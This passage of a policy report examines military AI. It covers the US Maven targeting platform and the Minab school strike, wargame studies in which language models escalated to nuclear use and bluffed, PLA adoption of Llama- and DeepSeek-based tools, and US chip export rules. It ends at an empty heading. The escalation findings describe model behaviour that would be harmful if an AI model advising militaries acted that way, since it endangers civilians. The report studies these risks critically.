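The first day was about three times as intense as the average, which suggests that the opening barrage used up targets people had prepared long before. Albergotti's reporting for Semafor supports this reading. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026), he describes a list that the United States had compiled over decades, and writes that AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. Maven may still have made it possible to assign aircraft and missiles to so many targets at once.

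Some widely repeated numbers do not fit the official ones. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites reports of about 5,000 targets in the first 96 hours, 2,000 of them generated by xAI's model Grok. But on March 5, after more than 96 hours of war, Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) gave a total of just over 2,000 targets from all sources. CSIS calls the first day's 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Cooper said the campaign was nearly "double the scale" of the "shock and awe" assault on Iraq in 2003. If American forces reached about half that scale in 2003 without Maven, a tenfold gain cannot be right for the campaign as a whole, though it may hold for some narrower measure.

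### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Woodcock and Dorsey count at least 157 dead, including 120 schoolchildren. Other published counts range from more than 150 to 175.

The school had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A wall had separated it from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016, and by 2026 the school had its own website, according to the Air Force Times. American target records still showed a military site. The New York Times reported on March 11 that a preliminary Pentagon investigation had found the United States responsible, and sources told the Washington Post (2026) much the same. More than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) noted that the US government had neither directly accepted blame nor released its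 findings, which were still unpublished in late September. Cooper testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

AI probably did not put the school on the target list. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause, and Albergotti's sources blamed the people who maintain the list. They said the base was a "deliberate" target, which analysts select in advance and military lawyers review. People look at such targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and usually send one for computer-vision analysis only if they notice something odd. The age of the error supports the officials' account, though they have an interest in protecting a system they plan to expand. Klare describes the school as part of an AI-generated list, but he also calls AI's role in the strike unclear.

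The Los Angeles Times later reported, according to The Decoder, that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that the analyst's note went unseen and the relevant systems did not communicate with each other. A former analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the database, said in a Sky documentary that staff were supposed to revalidate targets every three to five years and often did not. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said officials had ignored, for the sake of "expediency", repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, even though the targeting software displayed alerts.

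Woodcock and Dorsey think it is a mistake to ask only whether AI misidentified the school. International humanitarian law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and verification takes time. They argue that a platform that turns outdated records into strike options within minutes removes the pauses in which someone might have doubted the records, and that its polished interface makes the underlying data hard to question.

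This account persuasively explains how such an error could happen, but it does not yet show that this one happened that way. Staff working slowly from paper maps and the same database could also have bombed the school. To show that Maven mattered, investigators would need to find that reviewers had less time for this target, or looked at it less carefully, because of the pace Maven made possible. The CNN report comes closest to showing this, but expediency may have had other causes. Hegseth had also made "lethality" a priority, and in 2025 the administration ended a Pentagon programme that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. According to current and former officials interviewed for *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm.

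The military responded by using more AI, this time to check targets. According to *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, The Yeshiva World's summary of a September Bloomberg report, Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the platform. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. This is a sensible use of AI, since software that compares old and new satellite images could well have caught the wall. However, Maven still cannot correct the official database, so somebody must act on its flags for them to help.

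### Models in simulated crises

Choosing a target is a narrower task than deciding whether to escalate a war. Maven's language model can already suggest courses of action, so the advice such models tend to give matters. Researchers have mostly studied this by having models play the role of governments.

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published the best-known early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, in 2024. Eight fictional countries, all run by the same model, interacted over 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear strike, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios (a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times. All five models tended to escalate, often suddenly, and they built up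 arms even from the neutral start. Nuclear strikes were rare. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model safe and helpful, launched them most often, and its stated reason for one launch was "We have it! Let's use it."

In February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had much stronger models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself, making 21 games. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an actual action, so it could bluff. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. No model ever chose any of the eight options for giving ground, which ranged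 from a minor concession to surrender.

GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and lost all of them, but in games with a known final turn it escalated sharply and won three-quarters of the time. Testing it only in open-ended games would have made it seem cautious.

Such games can reveal tendencies that AI buyers should know about. If a model's restraint depends on whether the prompt mentions a deadline, officers may get different advice depending on how they phrase a question. And if models from different companies behave differently, switching vendors also changes the advice officers get.

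The nuclear percentages, however, do not predict what a headquarters would do. Payne built his games around nuclear crises and scored them by who won, so a model may have treated them as strategy games. Twenty-one games is also a small sample, especially when divided by model and deadline. Most importantly, the models in these games did not have to persuade anyone, whereas a staff officer who reads a model's proposal can reject it, ask for a milder one, or use it as an example of what to avoid.

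Two other studies address more directly how people and models differ or interact. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave the same fictional US–China crisis to 214 national security experts and to language models. They found considerable overall agreement, but the models could be more aggressive and reacted strongly to changes in the scenario. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. Over-reliance on the AI was most common among people who knew a little about AI, and it levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests a risk for the US military as it gives Maven to tens of thousands of new users, although the study's participants were members of the public with nothing at stake.

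Researchers could run a direct test by giving many teams of staff officers the same crisis scenario, letting a randomly chosen half of the teams use a language model, and comparing the plans. They could also deliberately bias some of the models towards escalation to see whether the officers notice.

### Decision advantage or more output per hour

The public record shows that Maven lets fewer people process more targets, but not yet that their decisions were better or that speed changed the course of the war.

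The best evidence on output comes from exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024, in which a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Output is a poor measure of judgement, though, because a smaller staff saves labour partly by giving up time in which someone might notice a mistake. If 20 people had to vet 1,000 targets in 24 hours, even without sleep they would have about 29 minutes of staff time per target, while a staff of 2,000 would have 48 hours. These are not estimates for Iran, where Central Command had far more than 20 people and had prepared many targets in advance. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it offers no measurements of either.

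More strikes also mean more mistaken strikes unless the error rate falls proportionally. If a new system halves the error rate but triples the number of strikes, there will be one and a half times as many mistaken strikes.

Supporters of Maven can point to a fall in Iranian attacks. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on March 10 that drone attacks had fallen by 83 percent since the start of the war and ballistic missile attacks by 90 percent. Faster targeting may have contributed, particularly against mobile launchers, which can move before a slower staff decides to strike. But heavy bombing from long-prepared lists could have had a similar effect. Shashank Joshi, cited by Defense One, sees "operational excellence" in the campaign but no "causal mechanism" connecting the targets to the aims of the war. Stanley himself said in September that the war had revealed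 the need for a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the munitions inventory. Producing targets faster does little good if missiles run short. Some of Vincent's sources in *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* also questioned the platform's early impact.

The Pentagon probably already has most of the data that would settle the matter:

- **Moving targets:** the time from detection to strike, and how often the target was still there. An improvement here would be real decision advantage, because it depends on acting before the enemy does.
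- **Reviews:** the minutes reviewers spent on each proposed target and the share they rejected. If both fell as the volume rose, people were approving lists more than judging them.
- **Errors:** the number of wrongly struck sites per thousand strikes, compared with earlier campaigns.
- **The language model's share:** the performance of similar staffs with and without one. Trump's order to phase out Claude within six months created a chance to measure this, since Central Command could compare its work before the change, during any gap, and with the replacement.

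## How China's military takes up AI models

The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders cannot judge its use of AI from a campaign like the one in Iran. They rely instead on doctrine, research papers and the thousands of purchasing notices the PLA publishes.

### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese leaders divide military modernisation into three stages: mechanization brought in machinery, informatization added networks and data, and intelligentization adds AI. The State Council's 2017 AI plan called for AI to support "command and decision-making, military deduction [war-gaming], defense equipment" and other uses. The government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress in 2022 that China would speed up work on "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities".

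*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains that the PLA plans to paralyse an opponent by striking the communications, sensors and command posts its forces need to work together. An American aircraft carrier, for instance, depends on satellites, data links and tanker aircraft, and an enemy who cuts it off from them may not need to sink it. The PLA wants AI to find such weak points and help strike them precisely. Like the Pentagon, it also expects AI to lead to faster and better decisions.

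China's military also has a domestic motive for adopting AI. Senior leaders distrust their officers' judgement, and software that recommends a course of action looks like a remedy. For about a decade, official military media have complained of the "five incapables", meaning commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises.

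### Military-civil fusion

China's state-owned arms makers have struggled to develop the technology for intelligentized warfare, so the PLA also looks to civilian companies and universities under a policy called military-civil fusion. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces the policy's origins to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007, and Xi made it a pillar of his defence agenda. It is supposed to bring civilian technology into the armed forces and force the old arms makers to compete. Chinese officials now use the term less in public, but their goals seem unchanged.

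Purchasing records suggest that China's military buys AI in something like a market, rather than the party simply commandeering what it needs. CSET found AI contracts from 2023 and 2024 for which 3,789 organisations had bid. They had commercial reasons to bid, because a small public contract can lead to unadvertised ones with better margins than civilian sales, and registered military suppliers receive subsidies.

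### What the purchasing records contain

CSET's first large study of this kind, *Harnessed Lightning*, analysed 343 AI contracts from a sample of more than 66,000 procurement records. McFaul and colleagues had 2,857 notices of AI contracts awarded between January 2023 and December 2024. (The two studies used different methods, so the difference does not measure growth.) They counted 1,560 winners and looked closely at the 338 that had won at least twice. Of these, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership, and most were founded after 2010. These companies won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions did, but the state-owned companies won the valuable ones:

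| Type of supplier | Total published value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of military electronics, won 90 contracts. The most successful private company, iFlytek Digital, won 20, including one for a speech translation system and one for a decision aid. It has close ties to iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that helped build China's surveillance systems.

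The sums are small. All the contracts with a published price came to $535.5 million over two years, while China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its armed forces. The number of notices rose from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20 percent. (McFaul and colleagues give 16 percent, which does not match their own counts.)

Probasco and colleagues studied an earlier step, the requests in which PLA units describe what they want. They collected more than 9,000 requests from the same two years. Many concern American strengths at sea and in space. Units wanted algorithms to pick out submarines from sonar data and calculate satellite orbits. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Another was for a deepfake system with a library of source material in at least ten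 languages. Budgets were mostly small, and many units wanted delivery within three to six months, which suggests they were buying prototypes.

Requests and awards show what a unit wanted and whom it hired, but not whether the product worked or whether soldiers use it. The public records omit secret purchases, and CSET researchers found no requests for major weapons. The PLA also publishes notices partly to attract companies that have never worked for it, so the records probably overstate the role of newcomers. Other researchers cannot easily check the requests, because the PLA has since taken them offline and CSET withholds the individual references.

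### ChatBIT, a military chatbot built on an American model

The best-known early case of the PLA adapting a language model is ChatBIT, a chatbot based on an American model. Six Chinese researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, published a paper on it in June 2024. Reuters drew attention to the paper that November.

The researchers built ChatBIT from a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. They fine-tuned the model by training it further on a small, specialised dataset of about 100,000 military dialogue records. They designed ChatBIT to process intelligence and answer commanders' questions, and hoped to extend it to strategic planning and training simulations. They reported that it outperformed some models roughly 90 percent as capable as GPT-4, but did not say how they measured this or whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service.

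Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta could not enforce that against people who already had the weights. Its head of AI research, Joelle Pineau, called 100,000 training records "a drop in the ocean". She had a point, because a collection that small can teach a model military vocabulary and a style of answering but cannot make a weak model strong. Days after the Reuters report, Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies.

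ChatBIT matters mainly because it was easy to make. A university laboratory can fine-tune a model of that size on a handful of chips. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, judged it very likely that others in China's defence sector had adapted models from Meta, OpenAI and several Chinese developers for intelligence tasks. Chinese military researchers also use models whose weights they cannot obtain, by training their own systems on the models' outputs. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a report by Reuters, describes a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents in which researchers did this with OpenAI and Anthropic models.

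### PLA tenders that name DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its open-weight reasoning model R1 in January 2025. In February the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented the P60, a military vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek. The PLA was using DeepSeek for non-combat duties by March, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank.

*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a Jamestown Foundation study, found dozens of notices in six months that explicitly asked for tools based on DeepSeek, a small number for a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day. Private companies won most of the contracts. Reuters, in a report that NDTV ran as *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, saw a dozen tenders from 2025 that asked for DeepSeek and only one that named Alibaba's Qwen.

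Two later collections show the range of uses. One is McFaul and Bresnick's April 2026 article, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. The other is a November 2026 investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China. Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports the investigation's findings on the tenders.

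| Date of notice | What the PLA wanted | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Models for a military office network | Zhipu's GLM |
| March 2025 | A cyber training range with "intelligent attack" | DeepSeek and others |
| May 2025 | 16 Nvidia H100 chips for modelling infrared and electromagnetic signals | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B |
| August 2025 | Translation, document writing, flight-path analysis | DeepSeek |
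| January 2026 | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | DeepSeek, Qwen |
| May, probably 2026 | Software development and AI agents on a network cut off from the internet | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax |
| July, probably 2026 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |

The "DeepSeek-70B" in the May 2025 notice is very probably the model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama on R1's outputs, so this PLA laboratory, like ChatBIT's makers, was building on an American model. At the usual two bytes per parameter, DeepSeek-70B takes up 140 gigabytes, so two H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, are enough to run it. Sixteen would let the laboratory run several copies or train the model further on its own data, but DeepSeek used about 2,000 chips to train V3, the model underlying R1.

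Open weights suit an army because a contractor can adapt the model on military servers without internet access, where the developer cannot see the work. DeepSeek therefore could not impose the kind of limits on the PLA that Anthropic tried to impose on the Pentagon. It also means that a tender naming DeepSeek does not prove that the company cooperates with the PLA. The US State Department says DeepSeek has "willingly provided" support to China's military, but that claim needs evidence beyond such tenders.

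The House committees report that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit visited the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, several times, most recently in August. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the company and the unit, but did not say what the visitors discussed. They also did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

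The dates give a rough idea of speed. The cyber range notice came two months after R1's release. If the contractor had the usual three to six months to deliver a prototype, the PLA would have had one five to eight months after the release. Routine use would take longer, so a year remains a reasonable guess for China's adoption delay.

### How China chooses its own suppliers

China restricts foreign technology in its state bodies on much the same security grounds that other governments give for banning DeepSeek. The main programme is known as *xinchuang*, short for "information technology application innovation", and it promotes Chinese hardware and software in place of foreign products. Cheung and Lau describe one beneficiary, Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company from a coal-mining region that is cleared for classified projects. It builds servers around Huawei's processors and Ascend AI chips,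 advertises their domestic components, and won one of the largest PLA contracts for DeepSeek tools. (In February 2026 the PLA banned it from bidding for a year for submitting falsified documents.)

Similar rules apply to civilian agencies. In December 2023, Chinese authorities published a list of "safe and reliable" processors and operating systems, all Chinese, and told government buyers to require products that meet this standard. In November 2025, Reuters reported that state-funded data centres had to use domestic AI chips, and that those less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed. China has fewer foreign AI models to exclude, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell there and companies need official approval to offer a chatbot to the public.

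The PLA has not applied its preference for domestic technology consistently. Many of its procurement notices require domestic technology, but McFaul and Bresnick mention hundreds between 2023 and 2026 for American-designed AI hardware, including chips under US export controls. Reuters found 35 patent applications by military-linked academics over two years that cited Nvidia's A100, and 15 that cited Huawei's Ascend. These applications probably exaggerate current dependence on American chips, because laboratories could buy the A100 legally until late 2022 and may still be using old stock. Nvidia says China has more than enough domestic chips for its military. Neither the patent applications nor the procurement notices establish how many American chips the PLA has.

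Foreign chips are much easier to replace for running a model than for training one. *DeepSeek被曝将采购16万颗华为芯片 推动国产AI算力部署* (2026), a report on the Chinese portal China.com, says DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia to run its models, but still trains them mainly on Nvidia hardware. Huawei is short of advanced memory and may need more than a year to deliver the chips. The PLA mostly wants to run and adapt models that others have trained, so it could manage with Chinese chips sooner than DeepSeek could. American chip controls therefore probably affect the PLA more through the quality of the models it can download than through its own chip purchases.

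### Obstacles inside the PLA

Chinese military researchers admit they are short of chips. Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who leads a research centre at the National University of Defense Technology, told Reuters in 2024 that American restrictions had affected their AI research "to some degree".

The PLA also lacks data. Hegseth counts two decades of combat records among America's advantages, and the PLA has nothing comparable. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles and found that defence experts were worried about collecting and managing military data, among other technical problems. Several of the requests that Probasco and colleagues collected were for basic records of ocean noise, salinity and temperature, which the PLA would need before it could train a model to detect submarines.

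Chinese military writers also disagree about how far to trust the models. Cheung and Lau cite experts at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy who consider R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles and say that the "more compact" V3 sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. (Both models have 671 billion parameters, so the experts may have had a cut-down version in mind.) Defence institutes complain of unpredictable delays, results that are hard to reproduce on a strained network, and tests too small to support firm conclusions. Other writers worry about tampering and data leaks.

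Supporters make bolder claims, some of which do not stand up well. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. That would give the planners about 17 seconds per scenario, too little time for any staff to seriously assess one. The system would have to assess more than 200 scenarios a second, so a conventional simulation probably handled most of the assessment.

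Command culture may be the hardest obstacle to remove. The PLA wants decision aids partly because it distrusts its officers, but officers need good judgement to notice when a recommendation is wrong and confidence to overrule it. If headquarters trusts the software more than the commander, few commanders will risk disagreeing with it. Probasco and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on such systems could make miscalculation more likely in a crisis.

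### How each side reads the other

Chinese scholars follow American military AI closely. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) covers the January strategy, the Pentagon's agreements with eight companies, and the wars in Venezuela and Iran. It treats American speed mainly as an oversight problem. It argues that the Pentagon, by buying from several companies, weakens the limits any one of them sets, and that secrecy on classified networks makes it hard to assign blame after a mistake. It finds too little public evidence to blame an AI system for what happened at the school in Minab. Its proposals, such as compulsory logs and independent audits, would suit any military. But the article is in English and about the United States, so it is a poor guide to what PLA planners tell each other.

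The argument for speed is easier to find in official Chinese texts. The 2019 white paper warned of "technology surprise" and a "growing technological generation gap", and concluded that China had to put more effort into military modernisation because the PLA lagged far behind the world's leading militaries. American authors also cite China to argue for speed. Trump did so in the June memorandum, and Probasco and colleagues argue that the PLA's short delivery times should push Washington to reform its purchasing.

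Chinese officers who want to move faster can cite the American use of Maven against Iran, while American officers' evidence of Chinese speed consists mostly of tenders, patents and prototypes.

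## US controls on AI chips for China, 2022 to 2026

Much of the American-designed hardware that PLA units request in purchasing notices is of a type the United States has tried to keep out of China since October 2022. US officials justify the controls mainly by what China's armed forces could do with AI. The rules also cover civilian buyers, because an online retailer can resell a chip or rent it to a military laboratory. BIS has rewritten the rules several times, partly because Nvidia, the American company that designs most advanced AI chips, kept finding products it could legally sell to China, and partly because the Biden and Trump administrations disagreed about how much Nvidia should be allowed to sell there.

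### From the first ban to the H20

BIS issued the first rule on October 7, 2022. The agency argued that China was using advanced computing to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate. *China AI and Semiconductors Rise*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, quotes the official aim of limiting Chinese AI for uses "contrary to U.S. national security and foreign policy interests".

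The 2022 rule covered only chips that calculated quickly and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition was meant to single out chips for training large models, which takes thousands of linked chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as its best chips but had slower links. Chinese companies bought hundreds of thousands of them, according to SemiAnalysis. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. The H800 stayed on sale for nearly seven months, according to *The H20 Problem*, a paper arguing for tighter controls from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

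In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the rule in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), dropping the condition about links. The revision relied instead on total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles, and performance density, TPP divided by the chip's area. The density test stops a company from evading the TPP limit by splitting a powerful chip into several smaller ones. Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) judged the revision more ambitious than the original rule.

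SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars* predicted that Nvidia could not design around the new rule and would have to go back to something like its 2017 V100. Within months Nvidia had designed the H20, which has only about 15 percent of the H100's TPP but reads its memory faster. The H20 is poor for training models but good for running them, because a chip running a model often spends more time fetching the model's weights than calculating with them. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and said in July that they could resume.

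### The AI Diffusion Rule

Even with a ban on sales to China, a Malaysian company could buy chips and pass them on. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to prevent this by regulating advanced chips worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, divided countries into tiers. Close allies faced few limits, China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained shut out, and most of the rest each had a quota of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) up to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s.

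The rule also created the first US export control on model weights. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of certain advanced closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. The reasoning was that a rival who obtains the weights benefits from the chips used to train the model without buying any. The control did not apply to open-weight models, which are already public.

In May 2025, two days before the main requirements were due to start, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, so no company ever had to comply. Industry and American allies and partners had protested, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS promised a replacement but took 18 months to produce one, and in the meantime companies could not be sure which parts of the old text still applied. The formal repeal in November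 2026 also removed the export classification for model weights. The US government can still penalise the theft of weights, but it no longer has an export rule written specifically for them.

### Selling the H200

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a 2024 chip more powerful than anything it had legally sold there before, in return for a 25 percent cut for the government. BIS put the policy into effect on January 15, 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then officials had reviewed such applications under a presumption of denial, which means they refused unless the applicant gave them a strong reason not to. They now decide case by case, provided the exporter meets these conditions:

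- **Performance:** the chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and it must already be on sale in the United States.
- **Quantity:** total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. The exporter must also show that the sale will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need.
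- **Customer screening:** the buyer must check who uses the chips, including over a network. The exporter has to list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
- **Testing:** an independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must check each shipment there before export. It may test a sample.
- **No military use:** the sale must comply with the existing bans on military users and uses.

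TPP is simple to calculate:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

The H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it is twice as fast, which gives the same result. When the bit lengths give different results, BIS uses the highest. The table applies the formula to the manufacturers' published speeds, rounded.

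| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | US licence review for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 | Case by case |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,500 | 3,200 | None (Chinese product) |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumed denial |
| Nvidia Rubin | 140,000 | 22,000 | Presumed denial |

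The H200 reaches three-quarters of the ceiling. The MI325X, BIS's other example, is less than one percent below it, so BIS probably set the ceiling with that chip in mind. The B200, from the generation that Nvidia began shipping in volume around the start of 2025, has more than twice the H200's TPP. Rubin, from the next generation, which Nvidia launched in January 2026, has almost nine times the H200's TPP, but that figure is for 4-bit numbers, which are less precise than those developers have usually used for training.

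The 50 percent cap applies to each product separately and rises with American sales, so it sets no fixed limit on China's total. If American customers have received a million H200s, Chinese customers may receive 500,000, which have about the same combined TPP as 220,000 B200s. The condition about American supply could matter more in a shortage. The Institute for Progress has proposed a method for judging whether H200 exports would take chips from American customers, and a list of questions that BIS could ask manufacturers. The number of chips exported to China will depend largely on how strictly BIS applies the supply condition.

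The rule relaxes the policy only for exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. A Chinese company that wants an H200 for a subsidiary in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial, though American officials could visit a data centre there more easily than one in Shanghai. The ban on military use depends heavily on what the buyer reports. A cloud company can screen its customers honestly and still miss a contractor who does not mention working for the PLA.

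### China's response to permitted sales

The commercial argument for selling chips to China is that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. China's government has its own reasons to prevent that dependence. In July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced that H20 sales would resume, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the chip. By November, the government had ordered state-funded data centres to use domestic chips.

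The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), published a month after the new rule, found that permission to buy the H200 did not appear to be altering China's push to build its own AI hardware and software. A month is early to judge, and private companies may buy chips that state-funded ones may not. Still, if China buys American chips until it no longer needs them while building up Huawei, the United States gives up some of its computing lead mainly for revenue.

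### The remote-access rule

Throughout these changes, Chinese companies could still legally rent chips in data centres in Singapore or Malaysia, which the Institute for Security and Technology called a path of least resistance for companies under restrictions. Chinese groups also bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. Wccftech's *China's Stealth Pipeline for NVIDIA and AMD Chips* cites a chip-industry source who told Reuters that as many as hundreds of thousands of chips may have reached such subsidiaries in a year. In mid-2026 the Commerce Department said it would enforce licence requirements on these subsidiaries. By August, after the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3, the department was also mapping which Chinese developers rented Nvidia chips abroad, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

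The replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule came in November and deals mainly with renting access to AI chips. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to the announcement by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). This is very unusual. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

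Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who sends the chips abroad, sends them on from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that supplies "significant" compute to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement simply by not asking. Renting out computing time is still not an export, although some summaries, including AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), say that the rule treats remote access as one.

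The rule also applies to chips already abroad. If a data centre in Johor bought chips for local customers and later starts renting a large share of them to a Chinese developer, the change of use requires a licence. Morrison Foerster reads the rule as having no minimum American content, so it would also cover foreign-made servers that contain American chips.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, at one data centre or across several linked to work as one. That is about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. DeepSeek's 2,000 H800s come to almost 32 million. The threshold limits how many chips a customer has at once, but not how long it keeps them. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly two months on its cluster. A Chinese company renting 750 H200s could do the same work in about five months without triggering the rule, but it could not train a 2026 frontier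 model in any useful time.

The rule requires no licence for commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see. This exemption is generous to companies such as ByteDance and hard to police, since the same chips can train a language model. The rule also does not cover data centres inside the United States. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), SemiAnalysis' report on the changes, notes that a Chinese company may legally build one there and use it from abroad. The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House of Representatives, could change that by giving BIS clearer authority over cloud services.

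A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk that chips there will be diverted. Shipments to companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter reports them. BIS also threatens import restrictions and tighter controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

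The dates are tight for an industry that signs leases for years:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| November 19, 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| December 21, 2026 | Last day for qualifying shipments already on their way |
| January 19, 2027 | Public comments close |
| February 17, 2027 | Data centres already serving large Chinese customers must have a licence or "face future export restrictions" |

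BIS justifies the rule on military grounds, arguing that a model trained or run on rented chips could help China develop weapons, conduct cyber-espionage and spread disinformation. It will review licence applications case by case, so in practice the rule may ban these rentals or only record who rents which chips.

Companies reacted before BIS had decided any cases. Nanos and colleagues cite a Korean report that Nvidia had told the makers of its AI servers to stop deliveries to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. They add that operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips and that banks have frozen loans. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI, and expects that Chinese developers may move training to China and keep running their models overseas.

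### Megaspeed and Jensen Huang's testimony

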